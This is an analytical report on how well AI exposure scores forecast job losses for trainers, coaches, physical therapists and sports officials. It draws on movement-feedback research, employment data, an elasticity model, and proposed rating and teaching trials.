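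Rai and Kovashka adapted a model trained on basketball and soccer feedback to rock climbing, using material that was already available: 18,615 clips from climbing competitions with the commentators' remarks, and the text of a coaching manual. A language model had first discarded about 80% of the commentary because it contained nothing about how the climbers moved. The added material raised scores for similarity to experts' climbing feedback by 25% to 106%, depending on the measure. The 106% gain was on a measure of exact word sequences, where scores for this kind of text start very low, so even a small absolute improvement produces a large percentage.

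Rai and Kovashka also criticise the measures used to score feedback. "The shooter is shooting the ball poorly" is close in meaning to an expert's explanation that the release came too late because the hips turned slowly, but it doesn't tell the player what to change. BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts, barely separates good feedback from bad. In Ito's basketball test, an untrained model scored 75.5 on it and AIDE scored 76.8. Rai and Kovashka propose scoring feedback on how specific it is and whether a learner could act on it. Trainers would recognise both standards, though their shortest cues might score poorly on specificity.

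### Judgements that time can check

In the general movements assessment, a trained observer watches a baby's spontaneous movements and judges the risk of cerebral palsy, a group of disorders of movement and posture. *Machine Learning of Infant Spontaneous Movements* rates this assessment and brain imaging as the most accurate ways to estimate the risk before the age of five months. Doctors usually diagnose cerebral palsy between 12 and 24 months. The assessment depends on "qualitative perception" and takes considerable training to learn.

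Groos, Adde and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Method to Predict Cerebral Palsy*, trained a neural network to predict the condition from the spontaneous movements of infants at high risk. The important difference from StreamCoach's task is that the child's later diagnosis shows whether the prediction was right. The system therefore does not have to learn from what observers can put into words, and researchers can judge it and the observers by the same outcome. In principle, it could also pick up signs that no observer has noticed. Two other groups have tried to automate the observers' assessment: Gao, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Automating General Movements Assessment with quantitative deep learning*, and Passmore, Kwong and colleagues (2024), in *Automated identification of abnormal infant movements from smart phone videos*.

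As such systems get closer to matching trained observers, it becomes harder to argue that machines cannot judge by impression. It is less clear whether they would take the observers' work. According to Passmore and colleagues, only half of babies with cerebral palsy show obvious risk factors at birth, so finding the others would mean screening many more babies, and there are too few trained observers to do it. A machine used for this screening would mostly assess babies whom nobody is assessing now.

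Predicting an outcome is also a narrower task than coaching. The observer makes one judgement about each baby and does not have to correct how it moves. The equivalent for a coach would be predicting which athletes will be injured, and a club could in time record who was. Choosing a cue for the next repetition requires different records, which show what a learner did before and after each correction.

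Walking is another movement that clinicians often judge by eye. Laboratories measure it with reflective markers on the patient and special cameras. Ji and colleagues cite OpenCap, a markerless tool from 2023 that estimates joint movement and some of the forces involved from smartphone video taken outside the laboratory. Force matters to a physical therapist because a patient may protect a weak leg by shifting effort to other muscles while the joint angles still look normal. BioCoach uses only angles and would miss this shift, but Ji and colleagues hope to add a way to detect it.

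After a machine measures a patient's walk, the therapist still has to decide what to do about it, and the measurement may not save any of the time that the 2023 rubric counts.

### Apple's camera

People can already use a phone to check their own movements. Kadri (2026), in the Indian newspaper *Gujarat Samachar*, reported in October that Apple had developed a feature that uses the camera to alert people to wrong movements during exercise and to check their flexibility, balance and strength. The feature analyses the video without recording or sharing it. The Gujarati headline means roughly that Apple's AI will guide people through their exercises and nobody will need a gym trainer.

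The feature appears to belong to Apple's redesigned Health app. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Expands Redesigned Health App to More Languages in iOS 27.3 Beta*, lists on-device movement evaluations among the app's functions. Apple presented the app in September, withdrew it from a test version of the iPhone's software in October without explanation, and brought it back in November, according to Mangalam (2026) in *Apple’s redesigned Health app returns in iOS 27.3 beta*. Apple then extended it to Chinese, French, Spanish and several other languages, and promised health insights to "millions of people worldwide" in *Redesigned Health app expands language support*.

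Apple also sells a more conventional substitute for some of a trainer's work. Its Gym Strength programme, described in Levytam's (2026) *Apple Fitness+ Adds Personalized Gym Strength Plans in iOS 27.3 Beta*, builds four-week plans around a person's goals and equipment, adjusts them to the progress the person logs, and tracks repetitions and weight on a watch. A rater with the 2023 rubric would already count these tasks as at least partly exposed. Checking someone's flexibility and balance resembles another of O*NET's tasks for trainers, assessing a person before designing a programme, which is also partly exposed in the hand-made labels. A reviewer in Tom's Guide's *I tried Apple’s new at-home wellness assessment in iOS 27* found the assessment's results valuable.

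The alert about a wrong movement is different, because it addresses the one task that the rubric scores at zero. For now, it is evidence that a large company thinks the task is worth attempting. A product description doesn't show how often the alerts are right, and a feature can sell well while missing most drifting knees. The camera's angle may also hide the fault that matters to a lifter. But the feature could affect the trade without matching a good trainer. It competes mostly with exercising alone, and people who would never have paid for a trainer may accept some false warnings to get a few useful ones.

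### Touch, support, fear and pain

StreamCoach, BioCoach, AIDE and X-AQA all work from images or joint positions. They receive no sound, so they would miss a client's audible breathing or her remark that her knee hurts. They also have no sense of touch, and better video models would not supply what a therapist feels when she bends a patient's knee. A trainer can move to get a better view, but Ji and colleagues warn that loose clothing, awkward camera angles and hidden limbs distort the joint positions their system needs.

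Some jobs combine judging movement with physical support. Someone who spots a lifter has to judge from the bar's speed whether she will finish the repetition, and be ready to take the bar if she won't. Software could plausibly learn to make that judgement from video, since failed lifts are easy to label, but a phone cannot catch the bar. Nor can it steady a stroke patient during a first attempt to stand, as a therapist does. In such cases, software could take over the visual judgement, which would raise the exposure of part of the task, but a person would still have to be there.

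A video-language model with a microphone could receive signs of fear and pain, which show in people's faces, hesitation and speech. But the expert comments in these datasets are about technique, and the scoring rewards agreement on technique. A system that detected that a climber was frightened and suggested an easier route would get no credit for it unless the expert happened to say the same. Ito's and Ji's systems would have less to go on, because a stick figure has no facial expression, although BioCoach keeps the video alongside it. Scores on these benchmarks, whether low or high, are therefore weak evidence of how well a machine could read fear or pain.

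The same gap affects safety. BioCoach measures deviations from a model movement, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their model movements may miss variants of an exercise and versions adapted to a person's limits. BioCoach could tell a patient with a stiff hip, who has learned to squat safely in her own way, that every repetition is wrong. Her therapist would know why she moves like that. In a video session, a camera also captures most of what the therapist sees, so the therapist's advantage comes largely from what the patient has said and what the therapist felt when last examining the hip.

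## From a score to a forecast of jobs lost

How well a camera judges a squat does not show how many trainers will lose work. Turning an exposure score into a forecast of substitution also takes facts about the market for lessons. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink name three things that a forecast from their own index would need: the share of an occupation's tasks that machines can take over, whether the wages saved would cover the cost of building the system, and how much more people would buy at a lower price. For instructors, it also matters whether clients want a human teacher and what the law requires.

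The median American trainer earned $22.20 an hour in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fitness Trainers and Instructors*, so a gym saves little by replacing one hour of one trainer's work. But a software company can sell the same product to the clients of all 370,100 trainers. If those trainers all worked full time at the median wage, they would earn about $17 billion a year. Many work part time, so the real figure is lower, but it could still tempt a company that can use the phone cameras most people already carry.

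### Complements and substitutes

Technology and workers are complements when each is of little use without the other, and substitutes when either can do the job. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give the examples of pilots with autopilot, who are complements, and cashiers with self-checkout machines, who are substitutes. Steele and Cruz illustrate the difference with a standard formula for output, Y, made from technology, A, and human work, H:

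Y = [½A^ρ + ½H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is negative for complements and approaches 1 for close substitutes. With 10 units of each input, output is 10. If the technology becomes twice as efficient, output rises to 13.3 when ρ is −1 and to 14.8 when ρ is 0.8.

The gap is wider for a firm that wants only the same output as before. By the same formula, the human work it needs would fall from 10 units to 6.7 in the first case and to 1.8 in the second. Both cases would get the same score on an exposure index, because the technology has improved by the same amount in each.

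A training plan and a supervised session are probably complements for someone learning to lift weights, because the plan helps less if she does the exercises badly and supervision helps less if the exercises don't suit her. For a client with five years' experience, they may be closer to substitutes, since she could follow a good plan alone.

### If AI wrote the training plans

Suppose trainers in a small town spend five hours a month on each client, four in the gym and one on planning, and charge $40 an hour, or $200 a month. The town has 100 clients, who need 500 hours of trainers' time a month. AI then takes over the planning at almost no cost, and competition lowers the monthly price to $160.

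Each client now needs 20% less of a trainer's time, so the number of clients has to grow by a quarter to keep trainers as busy as before. Whether it does depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which the number of clients rises for each 1% fall in price. If ε stays constant, the new number of clients is:

clients = 100 × (160 / 200)^(−ε)

| Elasticity | Clients | Trainers' hours a month | Change in hours |
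|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 112 | 447 | −11% |
| 1 | 125 | 500 | none |
| 2 | 156 | 625 | +25% |

The task has the same exposure in all three rows, but trainers' work falls by a ninth in one row and grows by a quarter in another.

The break-even elasticity is 1 only because wages make up the whole price in this example. If half of the $200 went on rent and equipment, saving one hour in five would still cut the time per client by 20%, but it would cut the price by only 10%, to $180. Elasticity would then have to exceed about 2.1 for trainers' hours to grow. Self-employed trainers who work in clients' homes are closer to the wages-only case, while the 55% of trainers employed by fitness and recreation centres are closer to the case with rent and equipment. If a gym kept the saving and didn't lower its price, hours would fall by 20%.

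Demand may also respond weakly to a lower price because training takes time as well as money. Suppose a client spends six hours a month on it, four at the gym and two traveling. If she values her time at $20 an hour, that adds $120 to her $200 fee, and a $40 discount reduces the $320 total by only an eighth.

Trainers would lose more work if software could correct movement too. Suppose an app monitors three of the four monthly sessions, the trainer takes the other, and the client pays $40 for the trainer and $10 for the app. With an elasticity of 0.5, the number of clients doubles, but trainers' hours fall from 500 to 200, a loss of 60% instead of 11%. With an elasticity of 1, they fall to 400. So the forecast depends heavily on whether software can correct movement, the one task that most indices score at zero.

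Employment and pay can also move in opposite directions. Steele and Cruz cite work by Autor and Thompson showing that automating the expert tasks in a job lets more people do it and lowers its pay, while automating the inexpert tasks has the reverse effect. If spotting a drifting knee is the expert part of a trainer's work, a camera that did it reliably would let beginners do the job. The number of trainers might then rise while experienced ones earned less, and a forecast of jobs lost would not include that drop in pay.

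### What clients pay for

The bureau's description of trainers includes watching clients to make sure their technique is correct. Its list of important qualities includes communication, customer service, listening, motivation, physical fitness and problem-solving, but not skill at spotting poor technique. The bureau explains that trainers need to motivate clients to keep them coming back.

Trials show that supervision makes exercise more effective. *The Role of Supervision in Resistance Training* (James Fisher and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies that compared people who lifted weights with and without supervision. Supervision improved strength by about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to about 0.7, but made little difference to body composition. *Effects of Supervised vs. Unsupervised Training Programs on Balance and Muscle Strength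 in Older Adults* (Lacroix, Hortobágyi and colleagues, 2017) found that supervision had an advantage of about 0.5 standard deviations for strength and power and 0.2 to 0.5 for various kinds of balance.

These results do not show why supervision works. An instructor might correct faults, persuade people to lift heavier weights, or get them to turn up. In a 2004 trial with 42 young rugby league players, Coutts, Murphy and Dascombe gave two groups the same 12-week programme, one with a strength coach present. The supervised players gained more strength, but they also attended more sessions, and players who attended more gained more. Supervision may also keep people from giving up. Stubbs and colleagues (2016) pooled trials of exercise for depression and estimated that about 18% of participants dropped out, with fewer dropouts when the supervisors were professionals trained in prescribing exercise.

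Walking is a useful comparison because an instructor has little technique to correct. Doctors prescribe it to people with intermittent claudication, leg pain caused by narrowed arteries. In a 2018 review for Cochrane, which pools medical trials, Hageman and colleagues compared supervised walking, a structured programme at home, and simple advice to walk. After three months, supervised patients could walk about 120 metres further on a treadmill than those with a home programme, and about 210 metres further than those given only advice. The advantage over the home programme was 0.37 standard deviations, close to the figure for lifting weights. Effects from such different patients and tests aren't strictly comparable, but much of the benefit of supervision evidently doesn't depend on a coach spotting faults in technique. These patients have to keep walking into pain, and someone standing nearby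 can encourage them to do it.

Jeffery and colleagues (1998) came closer to isolating accountability in a weight-loss trial with 193 obese adults. Some were assigned trainers who walked with them, phoned to remind them, and arranged make-up sessions. Others got money for attending. Both groups came to more of the supervised walks than people offered the walks alone, and those with both a trainer and money came to the most. But the extra attendance did not lead to more weight loss. If money can get people to attend about as well as a trainer can, the trainer's accountability has substitutes too, and a phone could supply some of them.

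A trainer's company may matter apart from the corrections they give. Feltz and colleagues (2014), in *Cyber Buddy Is Better than No Buddy*, had 120 students hold a plank exercise alone and then alongside a slightly stronger partner on a screen. Students with any partner held the plank longer than those without one, and the effect was greatest when the partner appeared to be a real person rather than a computer-generated character. None of the partners corrected anyone's form. The exercise lasted only minutes, though, and the novelty of an artificial partner could wear off over a year of training.

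Closer supervision seems to help when everyone trains alongside others. Gentil and Bottaro (2010) trained 124 young men on the same programme for 11 weeks, with one supervisor for every five men in one group and one for every 25 in the other. Bench-press strength rose by 16% in the closely supervised group and 10% in the other, and knee strength by 12% and 1%. But more of the closely supervised men trained with heavy weights, so they may have gained from pushing harder rather than from better technique. None of these trials had a supervisor who encouraged people without ever correcting them, so we can't say how much of the 0.4 comes from correction.

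If the benefit of supervision comes mostly from company and accountability, instructors could keep their jobs even if cameras detected faults better than they do. A low exposure score would then give the right forecast for a reason unrelated to perceptual skill. But people may not need company for every session. Lacroix and colleagues found that the advantage of supervision was much smaller when the unsupervised group had a few supervised sessions. Clients who learn this could buy one session a month instead of four, as in the example with the app, and trainers would need to find many more clients.

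### Whether clients and the law insist on a person

Some people prefer a human professional even where a machine is as accurate. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a person would do it, compared with about a quarter when a computer would, although both groups read the same accuracy figures. In their other experiments, people resisted mainly because they thought a machine would overlook what was unusual about them, and their reluctance faded when the machine's advice was presented as tailored to them.

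That reason fits coaching well, since clients want corrections that suit their own bodies and histories. It also suggests that the preference could weaken. The students made their choice years before most people had talked to a chatbot, and an app that records every repetition may seem more personal than a trainer with 40 clients. Preferences among people who already pay for a trainer are also a poor guide to the wider market, because someone who exercises alone to avoid the cost of a trainer is not choosing between a person and an app at the same price.

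The law protects physical therapists' jobs more than trainers' jobs. Every US state licenses physical therapists, and insurers generally pay for treatment that a licensed clinician provides or directs. Software can still reduce the hours a therapist spends on each patient, but the clinic usually needs the therapist's signature to be paid. Trainers have no comparable licence. Employers usually expect them to hold a certificate from a private organisation, but clients can use a training app that has no certificate.

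American medical device rules separate the two trades in a similar way. The Food and Drug Administration does not generally require approval for low-risk products that only promote fitness. An app that tells a healthy person to squat lower can usually reach the market without review, but one marketed as a treatment for an injured knee may count as a medical device.

Liability also gives gyms a reason to keep someone on the floor. Most trainers need certificates in first aid and resuscitation, and an app can't use a defibrillator on a member who collapses. But a gym could meet that need with one attendant for 50 members, so liability protects some gym jobs without protecting personal training. School coaches are better protected in this way, because a school has to put an adult in charge of a team whatever its software can detect.

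### Line calling in tennis

Tennis has already replaced a perceptual job almost completely. Line judges stood around the court and decided by eye whether a ball, sometimes travelling at well over 100 miles an hour, had landed in or out. From 2006, players at major tournaments could challenge a call and see a reconstruction by Hawk-Eye, a system that uses several cameras to calculate the ball's path and where it landed. The US Open removed line judges from most of its courts in 2020 and from the rest in 2021. Wimbledon followed in 2025, ending the work of about 300 line judges, though it kept about 80 people as match assistants.

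A line judge relies on a trained eye, fixed on the line as the ball arrives, while Hawk-Eye measures the ball's flight from many angles and computes where it landed. This fits Susskind's argument that a machine need not work as people do. In 2008, Robert Evans and Harry Collins, the sociologist who distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge, objected that viewers took Hawk-Eye's reconstruction for exactly what had happened, although its makers put the average error at 3.6 millimetres. Tournaments adopted it anyway, because line judges make larger errors and players accepted its calls.

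The chair umpire stayed, because someone still has to keep the match moving, deal with angry players, judge whether crowd noise put a player off, and step in when the system fails. At Wimbledon in July 2025, an operator mistakenly switched off the tracking on part of Centre Court, and the system did not call a ball that had landed out. The umpire ordered a replay of the point instead of calling the ball out himself. A person may be less useful as a safeguard once they have stopped making such judgements themselves.

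Line calling was easy to automate because each call has one right answer, the lines do not move, and the tournament could pay for cameras on every court. Correcting a squat usually has several acceptable answers, and the person has to act on the correction. Still, line calling shows that work done in person, at speed and by trained eyes is not necessarily safe from automation. It also shows why an occupation's score can mislead. Frey and Osborne's 0.98 for sports officials turned out to be about right for line judges at big tournaments but has so far been wrong for umpires, who belong to the same occupation.

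### What happened to the jobs

The early scores are now old enough to compare with employment. The table sets Frey and Osborne's probabilities beside figures the Bureau of Labor Statistics has published for different years. The figures for coaches come from the bureau's occupational profiles, the one for 2018 and the current one, and the earlier figure for trainers comes from the career site Vault's *Coaching and Sports Training*. The figures for officials come from the bureau's *Careers in sports* and *Umpires, Referees, and Other Sports Officials*.

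| Occupation | Probability of automation (2013) | Earlier number of jobs | Latest number of jobs | Change | Projected growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches and scouts | 0.013 | 290,100 (2018) | 298,800 (2025) | +3% | 6%, to 2035 |
| Fitness trainers | 0.085 | 356,900 (2018) | 370,100 (2024) | +4% | 12%, to 2034 |
| Sports officials | 0.98 | 23,100 (2023) | 19,300 (2024) | −16% | 6%, to 2034 |

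Physical therapists, with a probability of 0.021, also gained jobs, from a little under 250,000 in 2018 to more than 260,000 in 2024. The three occupations with low probabilities have grown and the one with a high probability has shrunk, as Frey and Osborne's ranking would suggest.

The match between the exposure score and the drop in jobs is weaker than it looks. The number of officials fell by a sixth in a single year, which is too sudden to be the result of cameras that few leagues can afford. Most officials work at school and amateur games, so the total barely changes when a tournament dismisses 300 line judges. The drop is more likely to come from sampling error in a small occupation, or from a change in how many part-time referees the bureau counted. The bureau also expects the number to grow again.

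Growth in the low-risk jobs was also slower than the bureau had expected. In 2018, it projected 11% more coaching jobs by 2028. Steady growth at that rate would have produced about 311,000 jobs by 2025, some 12,000 more than the actual number. Coaching jobs have declined since 2023, when there were 307,100. The bureau expected the number of trainers to grow by 13% over the same decade, but it had grown by about 4% by 2024. The pandemic, which closed gyms and cancelled school seasons, is probably the main reason for the shortfall. These counts could not show a small loss of clients to apps.

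Turnover would also hide it. The bureau expects about 74,200 openings for trainers each year, most of them to replace people who leave. Employers could cut the number of trainers by a tenth without dismissing anyone, by leaving half of one year's openings unfilled. Massenkoff and McCrory found signs of this in more exposed occupations, where unemployment had not risen systematically since late 2022 but hiring of younger workers seemed to have slowed.

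### What the official projections assume

The projected growth rates in the table are well above the average for all jobs, which is 3% for the decade to 2034 and 3.5% for the decade to 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assume that technology advances at about its historical pace, so the rates don't show that the government thinks AI will spare instructors. The bureau says it has no data on how AI might raise productivity more in some industries than in others, and warns that its methods would probably fail if progress became much faster. It expects more instructors mostly because an ageing population, employers' health programmes, and the popularity of yoga and Pilates are increasing demand. Physical therapist assistants, who take patients through exercises under a therapist's supervision, are among the ten fastest-growing occupations for similar reasons.

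Past projections for these jobs have been quite inaccurate. In an older edition of its profile of sports officials, the bureau projected 20% growth from 2010 to 2020, and it now counts fewer officials than it did in 2023. Massenkoff and McCrory report that occupations with higher observed exposure have weaker projections to 2034. This only modestly supports their measure, because the bureau's economists also study AI research and may lower their projections for the same occupations for the same reasons.

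In August 2026, the bureau began publishing its own exposure ratings, described in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. It ranks every occupation on five existing measures, including AIOE, the 2023 task-based scores, and measures based on logs of Claude and Copilot conversations. It takes the median rank across the three theoretical measures and the median across the two based on use, then sorts occupations into four groups, from low to very high. The bureau states that a category does not forecast job losses and that a low rating does not mean an occupation is safe.

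For instructors, the more important limits are in the component measures. The theoretical measures reflect AI as of mid-2023 at the latest, most of the five concern language, and all five treat a job as a set of independent parts. Taking medians does not remove a mistake that most of them share, such as giving a score of zero to correcting a person who is moving.

### How well exposure scores predict unemployment

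Employment totals are a crude test of a forecast about job loss. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, found that unemployment in an occupation can rise while its total employment grows, for example when firms replace workers who can't use a new technology with others who can. They collected monthly records of unemployment benefits from every US state for 2010 to 2020 and measured the risk for each group of occupations as:

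risk = unemployed / (unemployed + employed)

In the 2023 version of their paper, Frank and colleagues reported that Frey and Osborne's probabilities explained 0.1% of the variation in this risk between occupations, states and months. The best single score explained 10.7%. Lund and colleagues report that a combination of scores explained 29.8% in the final version. Adding the combination to a model that accounted for education, skills, season and state raised the share explained by 18 percentage points. Frank and colleagues conclude that the scores capture different aspects of exposure and that relying on any one of them will mislead.

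Their evidence against single scores is stronger than their evidence for combining them. They grouped occupations into about 22 broad categories, and a model with around a dozen scores has considerable freedom to fit the differences between 22 groups, whatever caused them. Testing the model on randomly held-out observations does not fix this, because the same groups appear in the training data. The records also run into 2020, when job losses in the pandemic depended partly on how physically close people worked to others, which many exposure scores indirectly reflect.

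The broad groups also make instructors hard to isolate. Coaches and sports officials are grouped with journalists and designers, fitness trainers with hairdressers and childcare workers, and physical therapists with surgeons. Self-employed people, who make up 14% of trainers, do not usually qualify for unemployment benefits, so a trainer whose private clients moved to an app would seldom appear in the records. The data also end before ChatGPT was released.

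More recent comparisons are mixed. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) tracked employment from 2019 to 2024 in 70 occupations that Microsoft's measure ranked among the most or least suited to AI. Jobs that Frey and Osborne had put at high risk lost 3% of their employment on average and those at moderate risk lost 6%, while low-risk jobs gained 1.9%, according to the Chicago Fed, where two of the three researchers work. These averages count every occupation equally, and one high-risk occupation, fashion and other models, grew by 131%. Without it, the high-risk group would also have lost about 6%. Frey and Osborne's scores therefore distinguish low-risk jobs from the others, but not high-risk jobs from moderate-risk ones.

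Microsoft's measure was no better at predicting job losses. Employment rose by 4% in the occupations it rated most suited to AI. In those it rated least suited, mainly manual jobs such as roofing and dishwashing, employment fell by nearly 10% in 2020 and was still 1.3% below its 2019 level in 2024. Wages rose slightly faster in the least suited occupations, by 25% compared with 22% in the most suited. AI is only one of the things that affect employment, and low exposure to it did not protect these workers from the pandemic.

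Unemployment shows a similar pattern. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, found that between 2022 and early 2025 unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by more among the least exposed fifth. That may have begun to change. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed* (2026) reported that 18 occupations the bureau had flagged as exposed lost 0.2% of their jobs in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. Customer service representatives, secretaries and salespeople accounted for much of the loss. If exposure to language models has started to reduce employment, it has done so in office and sales work, where the scores are most reliable.

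### Which way the forecasts err

The argument that forecasts overstate the threat to coaches, trainers and physical therapists depends mainly on what happens after AI takes over a task. Most of a trainer's exposure comes from plans, advice and records, and losing those tasks to AI reduces employment only if demand responds weakly to price. People also benefit from supervision even when there is little technique to correct. The employment record does not support reading a trainer's beta score of 0.38 as a 38% chance of losing the job.

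Forecasts may understate the threat to jobs because they treat some tasks as safe from automation. Line judges lost their work to a method that nobody could have predicted from a description of their skills. Apps that correct exercise through a phone's camera have been on sale for years, but Apple presented its version only in 2026, so employment figures that stop in 2024 or 2025 can't show its effect. The studies of older adults suggest that a few supervised sessions may provide most of the benefit, which would let clients buy fewer hours from a person and use software for the rest. Early losses would fall on self-employed trainers and people who never get hired, and the usual statistics miss both groups.

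These errors don't fully cancel out, and their balance differs between occupations. Forecasts probably overstate the threat to physical therapists, at least where an index scores them highly for their reading and record-keeping, because patients need hands-on treatment and insurers require a licensed therapist. They are more likely to understate the threat to a running coach who works entirely by video, since the clients already do without touch or in-person company. Gym trainers fall in between. Whether forecasts overstate or understate the threat to them depends on how strongly demand responds to price and how much of a session's value comes from correction, and these studies measure neither.

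Exposure indices systematically leave out perceptual skill or give it a fixed value, but this doesn't consistently bias job-loss forecasts in one direction. Whether it makes a forecast too gloomy or too hopeful depends on the occupation, the index, and what the forecaster assumes about clients.

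## Tests that would decide the matter

Exposure scores for instructors may be about right, may overstate the threat to their jobs, or may understate it. Comparing indices with one another cannot show which. But the three answers lead to different predictions about what would happen if raters watched the work, if people learned a movement from a machine, or if camera coaching reached some places before others:

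| Test | If the scores are about right | If they overstate the threat | If they understate the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters see the work, not only O*NET's sentence | Scores hardly change | The job's score falls, because correction fills more of the day than its one line suggests and raters still put it near zero | The score for correcting clients rises |
| Learners train with a person, with AI or with neither | People teach clearly better than AI | People teach clearly better than AI | AI teaches about as well as people |
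| Camera coaching reaches some places first | Trainers lose roughly the hours that AI saves on planning | Trainers' hours and prices hold up or rise | Hours, prices or the number of new trainers fall |

People who trust the exposure scores and people who find them alarmist would both expect humans to teach better than AI. A teaching trial can therefore show whether a score of zero for correcting clients is wrong, but not whether the rest of a trainer's score exaggerates the threat. Researchers should publish their predictions before they collect data, because forecasters can explain almost any result afterwards.

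### Checking a score against something outside it

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies ideas from psychology and political science to scores that computers calculate. Many of these scores stand for something nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness, so their makers have to measure something else instead. Occupational AI exposure can't be observed directly either.

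One of their examples comes from American healthcare. Some health systems chose patients for extra care using models whose makers took a patient's likely costs as a sign of need. But Black patients often had less access to care, so they cost less than white patients with similar needs. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients one model picked were Black. They traced the fault by comparing the model's scores with patients' health, which the model did not use. A comparison with another model based on costs would have missed it.

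The psychologist Messick distinguished two ways a score can go wrong, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies this distinction to tests of how well people use AI. A test may leave out part of what it is supposed to measure, as O*NET's task list for coaches leaves out correcting a movement. Or its scores may depend on something irrelevant, as when a trainer's exposure score falls because he demonstrates the exercises himself. A fuller description of the job would fix only the first fault.

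### Scoring a task from a sentence, an account and a film

In a rating test, researchers could use 20 tasks in which an instructor watches or handles someone, and 20 that one sentence describes well, such as keeping stock of equipment. Each rater would score a task from only one randomly chosen version: the O*NET sentence, a practitioner's account, or a film of the work. The account should come from cognitive task analysis, the step-by-step interviewing that recovered many of the surgeons' missing steps. The film should show ordinary sessions, including moments when the instructor says nothing.

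The raters would need a rubric that does not automatically score physical tasks as zero, or the in-person tasks would get that score in every version. O*NET's task list for coaches has no sentence about correction to compare with the film, so researchers would also have to let raters add tasks they saw that were not on the list.

Longer material can change ratings even when it adds nothing useful. Mouchel and colleagues could not tell which of their three aids had lowered their models' scores, and they suggest adding one at a time. A rating test could include a fourth version, the O*NET sentence padded with true but irrelevant facts about the job. If the padded sentence changed scores as much as the practitioner's account did, the account's content would not explain the change. The stock-keeping tasks are a second check, since their scores should stay about the same in every version.

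Raters could work in pairs, one who has done the job and one who builds AI systems. Language models could rate many more tasks, but they disagree with one another, so researchers would need several models and several answers from each for every task. Mouchel and colleagues drew only one answer per task, so they could not tell how often a model would contradict itself. Jacobs and Wallach call this kind of consistency test-retest reliability. In one of their examples, a New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. If raters' second scores differed from their first as much as the film scores differed from the sentence scores, the experiment would not show that film changes the ratings.

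Researchers should look at the task's score, because the occupation's score would barely change. If raters moved the correction task from 0 to ½, the hand-made score for fitness trainers would rise only from 0.38 to 0.40. Researchers should also use the films to measure how long instructors spend on each task, so they can weight the scores by time.

A rise in the correction score would suggest that O*NET's sentence had made exposure look too low, and a fall would suggest that it had made exposure look too high. Neither result would prove the new score right, since raters might be too impressed by an expert on film or by a good advertisement for an app. For some tasks, researchers could compare the ratings with measured performance, such as how often software detects a knee drifting inward. Mouchel and colleagues propose a similar preregistered comparison, in which people familiar with the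 occupation would label a random sample of disputed tasks.

A better description would not help if the definition of exposure were at fault. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, separates a broad concept from the precise definition researchers adopt, the instruments they build and the measurements they get. The 2023 rubric tests whether a task can be done in half the time. A trainer cannot watch a set of squats in half the time, and no film would change that. So raters should also judge whether a client could get an equally good correction without the trainer, which is closer to measuring substitution.

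### Teaching people to squat

In the teaching trial, researchers would assign beginners at random to one of four groups, all with the same exercises and the same number of sessions:

| Group | Who sees the learner | Touch | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer in the room | A person who can move for a better view | Yes | In person |
| Trainer on live video | A person, through one camera | No | At a distance |
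| AI feedback | Software, through the same camera | No | None |
| Exercise programme only | Nobody | No | None |

The live-video trainer and the software get the same pictures, so any gap between their groups comes from human judgement or company. The gap between the live-video and in-person groups reflects the combined effects of touch, presence and a better view. Researchers could isolate the effect of touch by adding a group whose trainer is in the room but may not touch anyone. To separate company from correction, they could add a group that gets AI feedback alongside a friendly person who never comments on technique. If those learners did as well as the ones with a trainer, the trainer's perceptual skill would not explain the benefit.

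The main comparison is between AI and the trainer in the room. Researchers who want to show that a cheaper method is about as good usually run a noninferiority trial, in which they fix in advance how much worse it may be. If they allow a margin of Δ standard deviations and the two methods are in truth equally good, each group needs

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²

Here z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% risk of wrongly passing the AI, and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of passing it if it is as good as the trainer. With a margin of 0.3, n is 2 × 6.18 / 0.09, which gives about 138 learners per group, or 552 in all. If 18% dropped out, as in the pooled trials of exercise for depression, researchers would need to recruit 169 per group.

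That margin is generous. Supervision improved strength by about 0.4 standard deviations in the pooled trials. If its effect on skill were similar, AI teaching could provide almost three-quarters less benefit and still fall within the margin. A margin of 0.2 would limit the loss to half but require 310 learners per group. The figure of 138 also assumes that learners' results are independent, although learners who share a trainer will tend to improve together. If each trainer taught ten learners and differences between trainers accounted for 5% of the variation, the groups taught by people would need about 200 learners each.

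The group taught by the trainer must also outperform the group given the programme alone. Otherwise, equal results for AI and the trainer might only mean that neither taught anything. With 138 learners per group, a two-sided test at the 5% level would have about a 91% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.4 standard deviations.

Researchers should measure skill some weeks after the last lesson, without feedback, because Ben's crochet showed how quickly a correction can disappear. They could film people doing the squat they had practised and a related exercise they had not been taught, then have assessors judge both without knowing who was in which group. Joint angles would be a poor main measure if the software had learned to correct them, because people could improve their angles without gaining the broader skill. Researchers would also have to analyse the results both for everyone they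 assigned and for those who completed the sessions, because skipped sessions make the groups look more alike, which favours the AI in this kind of trial.

Comparing injury rates would take a much larger trial, with about 430 learners per group for the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. If none of 138 learners got hurt, the true rate could still be about 2%. A smaller trial could record pain and the weight on the bar when a fault occurred, but these are rough substitutes for counting injuries.

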